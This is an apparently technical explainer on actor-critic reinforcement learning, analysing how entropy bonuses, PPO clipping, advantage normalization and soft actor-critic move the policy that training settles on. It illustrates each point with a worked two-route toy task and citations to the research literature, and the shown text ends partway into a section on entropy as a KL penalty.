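# Entropy bonuses, PPO clipping and advantage normalization: how they change what an actor-critic policy is trained to do

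## What do the actor and the critic each learn from?

Actor-critic methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that train two functions together. The actor, also called the policy, assigns a probability to each action available to the agent in its current situation. The critic predicts how much reward the agent will collect from then on. After each action, the agent uses the outcome to correct the critic's prediction. The sign and size of the prediction error also determine whether the actor makes that action more or less likely, and by how much.

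In the textbook version, the critic predicts expected reward and the actor changes so as to increase it. Practical implementations often modify the actor's training in one or more of three ways. An entropy bonus adds a term to the actor's objective that grows as the action probabilities spread out. Clipping limits how much one batch of data can change the policy; *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as the core of PPO. Advantage normalization rescales the scores that the actor learns from. With these additions, the actor no longer simply maximizes the reward that the critic predicts, and it takes some care to work out which of them change the policy that training settles on and which change only how training reaches it.

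### Returns, values and advantages

At time $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the actor's parameters (usually the weights of a neural network). The environment then produces a reward $r_t$ and a next state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from that point on,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

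where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting Schulman and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Tasks that always end can do without a discount, which means $\gamma = 1$.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, builds three functions on the return. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them,

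$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

so it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Because $V^\pi(s)$ is itself the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own choices, the advantages in any state average to exactly zero under the policy. An advantage is a grade relative to what the agent already does there, and it changes whenever the policy changes, even if the task stays the same.

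### The critic's regression

The critic is a function $V_w(s)$ with parameters $w$, and its training is ordinary regression. For each visited state the algorithm computes a target $y_t$ and lowers the squared error

$$L^{VF} = \big(V_w(s_t) - y_t\big)^2.$$

The critic's squared error is smallest when it predicts the average of its targets, so if the targets are right on average, the critic learns the expected return of the current policy. The simplest target is $y_t = r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1})$, the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state.

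That target depends on the function being trained. Implementations treat the target as a constant when differentiating, and as Murphy points out, the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective function. The update still converges to the correct values under suitable conditions in the tabular case, where each state has its own stored number, but it can diverge with nonlinear networks.

The error of this one-step prediction, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)$, doubles as a rough estimate of the advantage. Most PPO code uses a smoother version, generalized advantage estimation, which adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

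$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A smaller $\lambda$ makes the advantage estimates depend less on the noisy sampled rewards and more on the critic, so they carry more of its errors. In Murphy's pseudocode, the routine that computes the advantages also returns the critic's target, $y_t = \hat A_t + V_w(s_t)$. It computes this target before the advantages are rescaled, so the target is in the task's own reward units.

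### The actor's update

The actor never differentiates through the critic. It receives the advantage estimate as a fixed number and moves its parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

with $\eta$ the step size. A positive advantage makes the sampled action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Nothing in that rule obviously refers to total return. The link is the policy gradient theorem. Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected return from the start of an episode, which is just the average of $V^\pi$ over starting states, and $d(s)$ for the expected number of visits to state $s$, with a visit at step $t$ counted as $\gamma^t$. Then

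$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

The right-hand side is the actor's update averaged over the states and actions the agent meets, with step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. With exact advantages and no additions, the actor therefore performs gradient ascent on the value that an exact critic predicts at the start of the episode. The theorem is often written with $Q^\pi$ in place of $A^\pi$. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$, or any other baseline that depends only on the state, does not change the average update, because a state's action probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

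For example, suppose an agent can choose between two routes from the start state. Route A gives a reward of 1.0 and ends the episode. Route B gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state, where the agent has four actions that each give a reward of 0.9 and end the episode. Rewards are not discounted. Let $p$ be the probability that the actor takes route A.

| State | Action | Immediate reward | Plain action value | Advantage at $p = 0.5$ |
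|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Route A | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.05 |
| Start | Route B | 0 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Second | Any of the four | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

"Plain" means that only task reward counts. The second state is worth 0.9 whatever the actor does there, and the start state is worth $1.0\,p + 0.9\,(1-p) = 0.9 + 0.1p$. A well-trained critic therefore predicts 0.95 at the start when the actor is equally likely to take either route, and its prediction rises toward 1.0 as the actor becomes more likely to take route A.

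Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets $p$ through the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Working through the two advantages, $0.1(1-p)$ for route A and $-0.1p$ for route B, gives an expected update of

$$0.1\,p\,(1-p),$$

which is also the derivative of $0.9 + 0.1p$ with respect to $\theta$. It is positive at every finite $\theta$, so the actor drifts toward route A from any starting point. It slows down as it goes: the expected update is 0.025 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.009 at $p = 0.9$. A policy at which the expected update is zero is a fixed point. This task has one at $p = 1$, which the actor approaches without ever quite arriving, and another at $p = 0$, which any small preference for route A is enough to leave. In the second state all four advantages are zero, so plain training has no reason to prefer any mixture of the four actions over another. The plain margin between the routes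 is only 0.1, and route B leads to four equally good ways of finishing. The example has this shape because entropy is sensitive to exactly that.

### A complication from discounting

The theorem weights the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, but most code omits this weight. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined the policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO and soft actor-critic, and found that the implementations leave it out. Only one of the eight associated papers acknowledged the omission.

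They then proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two successive decisions, with a reward of 1 only if the agent chooses correctly both times. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the correct choices, the discounted return is $\gamma p_1 p_2$. The true gradient has a factor of $\gamma$ in both components, but the common update drops it from the component for the later decision. The mixed second derivatives of a smooth function are equal, but those implied by this update differ by an amount proportional to $1-\gamma$.

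In this example the flaw is harmless, since both components stay positive and the actor still ends at the best policy. An actor's effective objective is better understood as whatever its expected update increases, judged by where the update stops, than as the function whose gradient it follows, since there may be no such function. The omission also matters less for discounts near 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient, with a bias bounded in proportion to $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ the problem disappears, which is why the two-route task has no discount.

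### PPO's full loss

PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, freezes a copy of that policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and then takes many gradient steps on the same batch. In the simulated-robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, each batch held 2,048 time steps, which the optimizer went through ten times in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps per batch. After the first of those steps the policy that is learning is no longer the policy that gathered the data. PPO accounts for this with the probability ratio

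$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

which equals 1 at the start of each batch. At that point the gradient of $\rho_t \hat A_t$ is $\hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, the same update as before.

The full quantity that PPO maximizes on a batch is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big) \;-\; c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - y_t\big)^2 \;+\; \tau\,H[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big].$$

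The hat on the expectation means an average over the batch. The critic's loss has a minus sign because the objective is maximized and the loss should be minimized. $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. It is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight on the entropy, $\tau$, is the temperature (Schulman and colleagues write $c_2$).

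Clipping is in the first term, where it removes the gain from pushing the ratio past a limit set by $\epsilon$, usually 0.2. The entropy bonus is the last term. Normalization has no symbol in the formula because the code applies it to $\hat A_t$ beforehand, subtracting the mean advantage and dividing by the standard deviation. Schulman and colleagues never mention this step, but it has become part of how people describe the algorithm. *Beyond Softmax* (2025), a paper on representing discrete choices that trains a model with PPO, gives essentially the same three-part formula and adds that the advantages "are normalized per mini-batch".

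The entropy bonus is optional even in the original paper. The Atari runs used $\tau = 0.01$ and $c_1 = 1$. The simulated-robot comparisons used no entropy bonus, and $c_1$ was irrelevant because the actor and critic shared no parameters.

None of the three additions changes the critic's usual target $y_t$. The rewards that make up the target do not include the entropy of later states, although in soft actor-critic they do. The ratio that PPO clips appears in the actor's loss, not in the critic's regression. Normalization should come after the code has computed $y_t$, because a target built from normalized advantages would no longer be in units of reward. Some implementations also clip the critic's error, as Murphy's PPO pseudocode does, but that limits how the critic moves toward its target without changing the target itself.

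The critic still predicts plain return, while the actor trains on a different objective. The additions affect the critic indirectly, because it predicts the return of the actor's current policy. An entropy bonus that makes the policy more random lowers its plain return, and so lowers what a correct critic predicts. If the actor and critic share a network, the gradients of all three loss terms also pass through the same weights.

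### Three things an addition can change

The actor's expected update is a sum of contributions, one for each state the agent visits. Adding a technique such as an entropy bonus or clipping can change that sum in three ways, some of which matter much more than others.

(a) The addition can move the fixed point. This happens when its contribution to the update is nonzero at the policy where the plain update stops. Training then settles on a different policy, and more data or a better critic will not remove the difference.

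(b) It can change the relative weight of states, samples or tasks. If every state has its own parameters, multiplying each state's contribution by a different positive number does not move any fixed point, because each contribution has to reach zero separately. Neural networks share parameters across states, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another, and the relative weights determine which state takes priority.

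(c) It can change only the step size, by multiplying the whole update by one positive number. This leaves the update's direction and the fixed points unchanged, but training may become faster, slower or less stable.

Nota and Thomas give an example of how much harm a change in the relative weight of states can do. One parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action 1 in every state, and $\gamma = 0$, so only immediate rewards count. The reward for action 1 is 2 higher than for action 2 in the first state and 4 lower in the second. The correctly discounted update gives the second state no weight, so it is $2p(1-p)$ and drives the actor to action 1. This maximizes the discounted return. It also maximizes the undiscounted return, because the large rewards later in the episode favor action 1 too. Leaving out the outer discount gives both states equal weight. The update becomes $2p(1-p)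 - 4p(1-p) = -2p(1-p)$, and the actor converges on action 2 everywhere, which is the worst policy available by either measure, even though the advantages are exact. If the first state had its own parameter, that parameter would go to action 1 under either weighting, maximizing the discounted return.

The two-route task is simpler because its start state has its own parameter. Multiplying $0.1\,p\,(1-p)$ by any positive number still moves the actor toward route A, whether the number scales the whole update or only the start state's part. An addition can change where the actor ends up only if it puts a new term into the update and that term is large enough relative to the margin of 0.1.

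## What does an entropy bonus in the actor's loss alone change?

An entropy bonus in the actor's loss moves the actor's fixed point to a policy that keeps some probability on every action, including those with lower value under a perfectly accurate critic.

The bonus is older than deep reinforcement learning. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, cite Williams and Peng (1991) for it, while Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, cite Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. It became routine with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that runs several copies of the agent in parallel. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, gives the actor's update as

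$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big) + \beta\,\nabla_\theta H[\pi_\theta](s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the sampled return and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The stated purpose was exploration, by "discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". An actor that puts nearly all its probability on one action hardly ever samples the others, so it gets no advantage estimates that could correct a mistake. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives the same reason. PPO inherited the term, with the temperature $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. In A3C, as in PPO, the bonus covers only the entropy of the current state and stays out of the critic's target.

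### Where the actor stops

The gradient of the entropy in one state is $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. Adding $\tau$ times this to the policy gradient gives an expected update of

$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big[A^\pi(s,a) - \tau\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

The entropy bonus works like an extra advantage of $-\tau\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which is larger for less probable actions. An action with probability 0.01 gets an extra $4.6\tau$, while one with probability 0.9 gets $0.1\tau$.

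Now take the tabular case, with a separate number $z(s,a)$ for every state and action, which the actor turns into probabilities with a softmax. The component of the update for $z(s,a)$ is

$$d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,\big[A^\pi(s,a) - \tau\log\pi(a|s) - \tau H(s)\big].$$

In any state that the agent visits, this is zero for all actions only if the bracket is zero for all of them. The condition is therefore $A^\pi(s,a) = \tau\,(\log\pi(a|s) + H(s))$, or equivalently

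$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^\pi(s,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(Q^\pi(s,b)/\tau\big)}.$$

O'Donoghue and colleagues derived this result by a slightly different route. Training settles on a policy $\pi$ that is a softmax of the action values $Q^\pi$ at temperature $\tau$, where $Q^\pi$ counts only task reward. Because these are the values of that same policy, $\pi$ appears on both sides of the equation, and $Q^\pi$ already accounts for all the randomness in the policy's later choices.

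The critic correctly predicts the policy's return, but the policy does not maximize return. Without the bonus, any action that keeps positive probability at a tabular fixed point has zero advantage. Adding the bonus makes nonzero advantages persist indefinitely, because the entropy term cancels them in the actor's update.

The rewards affect the fixed point only through their size relative to $\tau$, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by ten. This is also why normalizing the advantages changes the strength of the bonus. A neural network usually cannot reach the softmax exactly, because states share parameters. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the fixed points are then those of a least-squares regression of $\tau\log\pi$ onto $Q^\pi$, up to a constant for each state. No small change to the parameters reduces the remaining error.

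### The two-route task with a bonus

In the second state of the two-route task, all four actions are worth 0.9, so the softmax gives each a probability of 1/4. The state's plain value is still 0.9. In the start state, where $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of route A, the expected update becomes

$$p\,(1-p)\,(0.1 - \tau\theta).$$

Plain training had only the 0.1 term, which stays constant. The entropy bonus adds a term that grows with $\theta$ and cancels the 0.1 at $\theta = 0.1/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the actor stops at $\theta = 1$, where it takes route A with probability 0.731. The critic then predicts $0.9 + 0.1\times 0.731 = 0.973$ at the start, so route A still has an advantage of +0.027 and route B one of −0.073, but the entropy term keeps the actor from moving further.

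| Temperature | Probability of route A | Critic's value at the start | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | less than 0.00001 |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the value used in PPO's Atari runs, the bonus barely lowers the return on this task. The effect depends on the difference in return between two actions, though. In a long game where a single action rarely decides the outcome, that difference can be much smaller than 0.1, and a temperature of 0.01 is then not small relative to it.

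With a single decision, the bonus weakens the actor's preference but leaves the better action more probable, whereas with several decisions it can reverse the preference. Suppose one of the four actions in the second state gives a reward of 1.05 instead of 0.9. The best plan is now route B followed by that action. At $\tau = 0.1$, the actor picks the improved action with probability 0.599, so the second state is worth only 0.990, slightly less than the 1.0 from route A. The actor then takes route A with probability 0.525. This preference is correct given the noise in the policy's later choice, although an agent that could act without the noise would do better with route B. At $\tau = 0.05$, the actor picks the improved action with probability 0.870, so the second state is worth 1.031 and the actor takes route B with probability 0.648.

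### What lowering the temperature restores

Many implementations anneal the coefficient, which means that they lower it toward zero during training. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that in the tabular case the fixed point then approaches optimal plain behavior, and the argument is short. Let $x$ be the difference in value between some action and the best action in the same state. The softmax gives the worse action a probability of at most $e^{-x/\tau}$, so its contribution to the average loss in that state is at most $x\,e^{-x/\tau}$. This expression is largest at $x = \tau$, where it equals $\tau/e$. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions the loss from one random choice is therefore at most

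$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\tau/e.$$

For the start state of the original two-route task at $\tau = 0.1$, the limit is 0.074 and the actual loss is 0.027. Losses from successive choices add up, so the total shortfall in discounted return can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the one-step limit, or 100 times that limit at $\gamma = 0.99$, but this shortfall still goes to zero as $\tau$ does.

The proof establishes where the fixed point lies at each temperature, but the actor also has to keep up with that point as it moves. In the two-route task, the fixed point $\theta = 0.1/\tau$ goes to infinity as $\tau$ falls to 0, while the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the updates, so under a fast schedule the actor falls further and further behind. The lag is harmless here because the actor is already close to the best policy by then. It would be more serious if the schedule removed the bonus while the actor still gave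 the wrong route the higher probability.

### Naive and proper bonuses

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel call the usual bonus "naive" because its update includes only one of the two ways an action affects entropy. The update includes how making the action more or less probable changes the entropy of the current state, but omits that the action leads to other states, where the policy may be more or less random. In the two-route task, route B leads to a state where the policy has an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, while route A ends the episode, but no term in the start state's update gives route B credit for this. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel use a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which amounts to an entropy bonus when the reference is uniform, and they liken it to penalizing "mental effort". In that analogy, the naive update penalizes the effort of the current decision without considering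 the effort of later ones.

If the goal is to maximize task reward plus entropy over the whole episode, the later entropies belong in the return. Over $n$ steps, and leaving out the critic's estimate of what follows them, the two updates are

$$\text{naive:}\quad \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - V(s_t)\Big) + \tau\nabla_\theta H(s_t),$$

$$\text{proper:}\quad \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\big(r_{t+k} + \tau H(s_{t+k})\big) - V(s_t)\Big) + \tau\nabla_\theta H(s_t).$$

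The extra term at $k=0$ makes no difference on average, because the policy's entropy in the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes there, but the terms from $k=1$ onward do matter. The meaning of $V$ also changes, because in the proper version the critic has to predict reward and entropy together rather than reward alone. In a task with only one decision, there is no later entropy, so the two versions are equivalent.

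Schulman, Chen and Abbeel compared the naive and proper versions on Atari games with A2C, a synchronous version of A3C. They set $\tau = 0.01$, trained for 320 million frames and averaged over three random seeds. They used hyperparameters already tuned for the naive version, without retuning them for the proper one. The proper version did as well as the naive one or possibly better.

Three seeds are too few to establish a small difference, although the tuning should have favored the naive version. The comparison may also be confounded, because an entropy bonus in the return rewards the agent for every step it survives. This encourages longer episodes, and in many Atari games a longer episode means a higher score. The effect seems to have mattered in the same paper's experiment with DQN, an algorithm that learns action values and has no separate actor. Adding entropy to DQN's targets helped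 a little, but subtracting the policy's divergence from uniform, which differs only by a constant per step, gave worse results than standard DQN. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel suggest that the constant may explain the benefit. Their A2C test also used the entropy form, so the constant could also explain any edge the proper version had there.

### Is the naive update the gradient of anything?

The A3C paper describes its update as the gradient of a "full objective function". This is correct in a task with one decision, where the function is expected reward plus $\tau$ times entropy. With more decisions, it is less clear what the function would be.

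Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, write out what A3C's actor tries to increase at iteration $k$. Translated into the notation used here, it is

$$\rho(\pi) + \tau_k \sum_s \nu_{\pi_k}(s)\,H[\pi](s),$$

where $\rho(\pi)$ is the average reward per step and $\nu_{\pi_k}(s)$ is how often the current policy $\pi_k$ visits state $s$. The update treats these visit frequencies as constants, but they depend on the policy, so after the update they are different. The actor climbs one function at this step and another at the next. (PPO makes the freezing literal, since every gradient step on a batch uses states that the old policy visited.) Neu and colleagues warn that such a process may never reach a stationary point. They say that they believe A3C does not converge, but they give no example in which it fails. They also point out that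 O'Donoghue and colleagues assume the fixed point exists, and prove neither that it is unique nor that gradient steps lead to it.

For a task without loops, like the two-route one, it is easy to show that exactly one solution exists. The rewards at the last decision are known, so that decision has a single softmax solution, and the earlier decisions can be solved by working backward from it. Existence and uniqueness are less certain when the agent can return to a state, because its policy there affects the values it is choosing between.

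If the entropy bonus uses fixed state weights, the actor's objective stays fixed as the policy changes. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026), a paper on multi-agent learning, analyzes an actor-only bonus of this kind. The bonus is an ordinary function of the action probabilities, and adding it to the average reward gives a smooth objective with an upper limit. The critic's equation does not change, so no new convergence proof is necessary for the critic. The difficulty therefore comes from policy-dependent weights, not from leaving entropy out of the critic. However, the reward part of the gradient still scales with $d(s)$, how often the agent visits state $s$. A fixed weight $\omega(s)$ gives that state an effective temperature of $\tau\,\omega(s)/d(s)$, so rarely visited states get a stronger push toward randomness relative to reward.

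Neu and colleagues show that the obvious candidate for the function the naive update follows changes from one iteration to the next. None of these papers proves that the update, with its usual weights, isn't the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas proved that only for the missing discount factor, which is a separate defect.

Neu and colleagues' own experiment also gives little sign that this causes trouble. An agent on a grid had to find the largest of three rewards, worth 5, 50 and 200, while estimating the transition probabilities from experience. They compared the naive objective with their corrected one, in which the visit frequencies change with the policy, steadily lowering the temperature for both. Over 20 runs per setting, the two performed very similarly. The problem was small and involved no neural network, so the result is only weak evidence that the naive objective is harmless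 in large problems.

An update that omits part of a gradient can still have the correct fixed point. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) studies a related omission in algorithms that learn from another policy's data. It proves that the incomplete update converges to a suboptimal policy in an example with three states, two of which the actor cannot tell apart. If the actor can represent enough distinctions between states, the incomplete update has the same solution as the full one. In contrast, when the goal is to maximize reward plus entropy, the naive bonus has a different fixed point from the proper update even when every state has its own parameters.

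### The bonus as an aid to optimization

One objection is that this takes the bonus too literally. People mostly add it because training works better with it, and few want a random policy at the end. On this view, entropy is a tool for getting to a good policy, and the displaced fixed point is a drawback that a small or shrinking coefficient limits.

The two-route task shows the benefit. Suppose the actor starts with a strong preference for the wrong route, at $\theta = -5$, where it takes route A with probability 0.0067. The plain update is 0.00066, so the actor barely moves. With $\tau = 0.1$ the update is 0.0040, six times as large and still toward route A. Both figures assume exact advantages, so the gain doesn't come from discovering unknown rewards. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2019), Ahmed and colleagues found that policy optimization can be hard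 even with exact gradients. They also found, from largely visual evidence, that in some environments but not all, a more random policy makes the objective smoother, which connects local optima and permits larger steps.

*Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) studies a tabular softmax actor when every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. In this setting, the squared gradient is at least a constant times the remaining gap to the best achievable value, which rules out flat regions far from the optimum. The constant is proportional to the temperature and to the square of the smallest action probability, so it goes to zero as the temperature does. The paper shows that with an exact critic, the noise in the actor's updates also shrinks toward zero near the optimum, and the number of samples the actor needs to get within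 $\epsilon$ of the best value grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$. With a learned critic, that number grows roughly like $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ in earlier global guarantees for actor-critic without entropy.

These results support the defense of the naive bonus only indirectly, because the critic that Labbi and colleagues analyze includes entropy, which makes theirs the proper version. Also, "best value" means the best sum of reward and entropy, so the $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\epsilon^3$ rates are for different problems. The constants are also enormous. The algorithm keeps probabilities away from zero by raising any that fall below a floor. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the floor in the proof is smaller than $e^{-16{,}000}$, and lowering the temperature to get closer to the plain optimum makes it smaller still. The analysis makes it credible that entropy improves the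 shape of the optimization problem, but provides little evidence of how much it speeds up a real training run.

In a grid experiment by Neu and colleagues, every method failed to reach even the middle reward when regularization was very strong. When it was very weak, they all settled early on a policy that exploited the middle reward. In between, most methods sometimes found the path to the largest reward, but one that held both its temperature and its reference policy fixed never learned the optimal policy. That method included entropy in its values, so it didn't test the naive bonus, but the pattern is what one would expect if entropy is useful during learning and harmful when kept permanently.

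It is also possible to overestimate how much of an actor's randomness comes from the bonus. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, analyze an actor-critic with no entropy term, no forced exploration and no resets. Starting from a uniform policy, the actor repeatedly adds a small multiple of the critic's estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ to the number behind each action's probability. (In the tabular case this is the natural policy gradient, which is not quite the update in A3C or PPO.) Equally good actions receive equal additions, so with an accurate critic they stay equally likely. Among all optimal policies, the one with the highest entropy spreads its probability evenly over the best actions in each state. With high probability, Hu and colleagues prove, the actor's divergence from that policy never exceeds

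$$\ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

during training, where $k$ is the number of actions. The proof requires rewards and transitions that are linear in the state's features, and an optimal policy under which the agent can get from any state to any other.

The limit is loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it exceeds 10,000, so an optimal action can still become extremely improbable. But it prevents the actor from abandoning such an action altogether, which is enough for their proof that the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy without an exploration bonus. The number of samples in the guarantee grows like $1/\epsilon^{16}$.

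This implicit preference for entropy only affects choices between equally good actions. In the second state of the original two-route task, it keeps an initially uniform actor uniform, whereas an explicit bonus would make the actor uniform from any starting point. In the start state, where one route is better, the actor of Hu and colleagues would continue toward route A, while a constant bonus at $\tau = 0.1$ stops the probability of choosing route A at 0.731.

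## What changes when entropy is built into the critic, as in soft actor-critic?

If the entropy bonus is only in the actor's loss, an action gets no credit for leading to states where the policy is more random. Adding entropy to the critic's target gives the action that credit. The actor and critic are then trained on the same objective, but that objective is the task's return plus entropy, so the policy can come to prefer a route with less reward because it offers more choices.

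The best-known algorithm of this type is soft actor-critic, or SAC. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot. SAC's objective is the expected sum of reward and entropy over the whole episode,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \tau H[\pi](s_t)\big],$$

where the expectation covers the states that the policy itself visits. (SAC papers write $\alpha$ for the temperature $\tau$.) A policy can therefore increase $J$ by being more random where it is, or by going to states where randomness costs little.

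### Soft values

For a fixed policy, $\tau H$ works like an extra reward in each state. The soft value $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of task reward and this extra reward from state $s$ onward. The soft action value $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ leaves out the entropy of the current state, because the agent has already chosen its action there. The two functions define each other:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big],$$

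$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\big[Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \tau\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the soft Bellman backup, a rule that turns any estimate of $Q_{\text{soft}}$ into a new one. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, when the number of actions is finite, repeating the backup converges to the policy's true soft action values. Counting entropy as reward makes this ordinary policy evaluation, and the extra reward is bounded because entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions.

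### The actor's update

Given the soft action values, the actor should choose the probabilities $\pi'$ in each state that maximize expected $Q_{\text{soft}}$ plus $\tau$ times entropy. Let $Z(s) = \sum_b \exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,b)/\tau)$. Then

$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\big[Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \tau\log\pi'(a|s)\big] = \tau\log Z(s) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi'(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,\cdot)/\tau)}{Z(s)}\right).$$

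The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. Since $\tau \log Z(s)$ does not depend on $\pi'$, maximizing the left side means minimizing the divergence. An unrestricted actor can bring the divergence to zero by matching the softmax. In continuous tasks the actor typically outputs a Gaussian distribution, so at best it reaches the Gaussian with the smallest divergence from the softmax.

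Haarnoja and colleagues prove that this step never lowers the soft value of any action in any state, and that alternating complete policy evaluation with complete policy improvement converges to the best policy in the permitted set. The proof covers the tabular case with finitely many actions. SAC takes single gradient steps with neural networks, so it has no such guarantee.

SAC's fixed point is $\pi(a|s) \propto \exp(Q_{\text{soft}}^\pi(s,a)/\tau)$. An actor-only bonus gives the same formula with plain action values in place of soft ones. In SAC, the critic predicts the quantity that the actor increases, so it is clear which function they maximize together, apart from the usual complications with discounting.

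### The two-route task with soft values

In the second state of the two-route task, all four actions give 0.9, so the policy there is uniform. At $\tau = 0.1$ the soft value of that state is $0.9 + 0.1\ln 4 = 1.039$. Route A still gives 1.0 and ends the episode, so route B has the higher soft action value and the actor takes it with probability 0.595. The soft value of the start state is 1.090, but the plain return is only $0.405 \times 1.0 + 0.595 \times 0.9 = 0.940$. When the bonus was only in the actor's loss, the actor took route A with probability 0.731 and the return was 0.973.

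In a task like this, with no discount and no chance in the environment, the entropies along an episode add up to the entropy of the distribution over complete paths. There are five paths, and each gets a probability proportional to $e^{\text{return}/\tau}$. A single path through A competes with four paths through B, so the odds of B over A are

$$4\,e^{-0.1/\tau}.$$

Route B becomes the more likely choice once $\tau$ exceeds $0.1/\ln 4 \approx 0.072$. At very high temperatures its probability approaches 0.8, because four of the five paths take that route, whereas with an actor-only bonus each route's probability would approach 0.5.

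| Temperature | Probability of A, actor-only bonus | Probability of A, entropy also in the critic | Plain return, entropy also in the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.216 | 0.922 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.405 | 0.940 |
| 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.649 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |

This effect can persist even if the randomness is switched off after training. If the agent always takes its most probable action, the actor-only policy at $\tau = 0.1$ takes route A and gets the full reward of 1.0. The soft policy takes route B and gets 0.9, which is less than it got when it sampled its actions.

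### Entropy bonus or KL penalty

The entropy in a state with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions can also be written as

$$H[\pi](s) = \log|\mathcal{A}| - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

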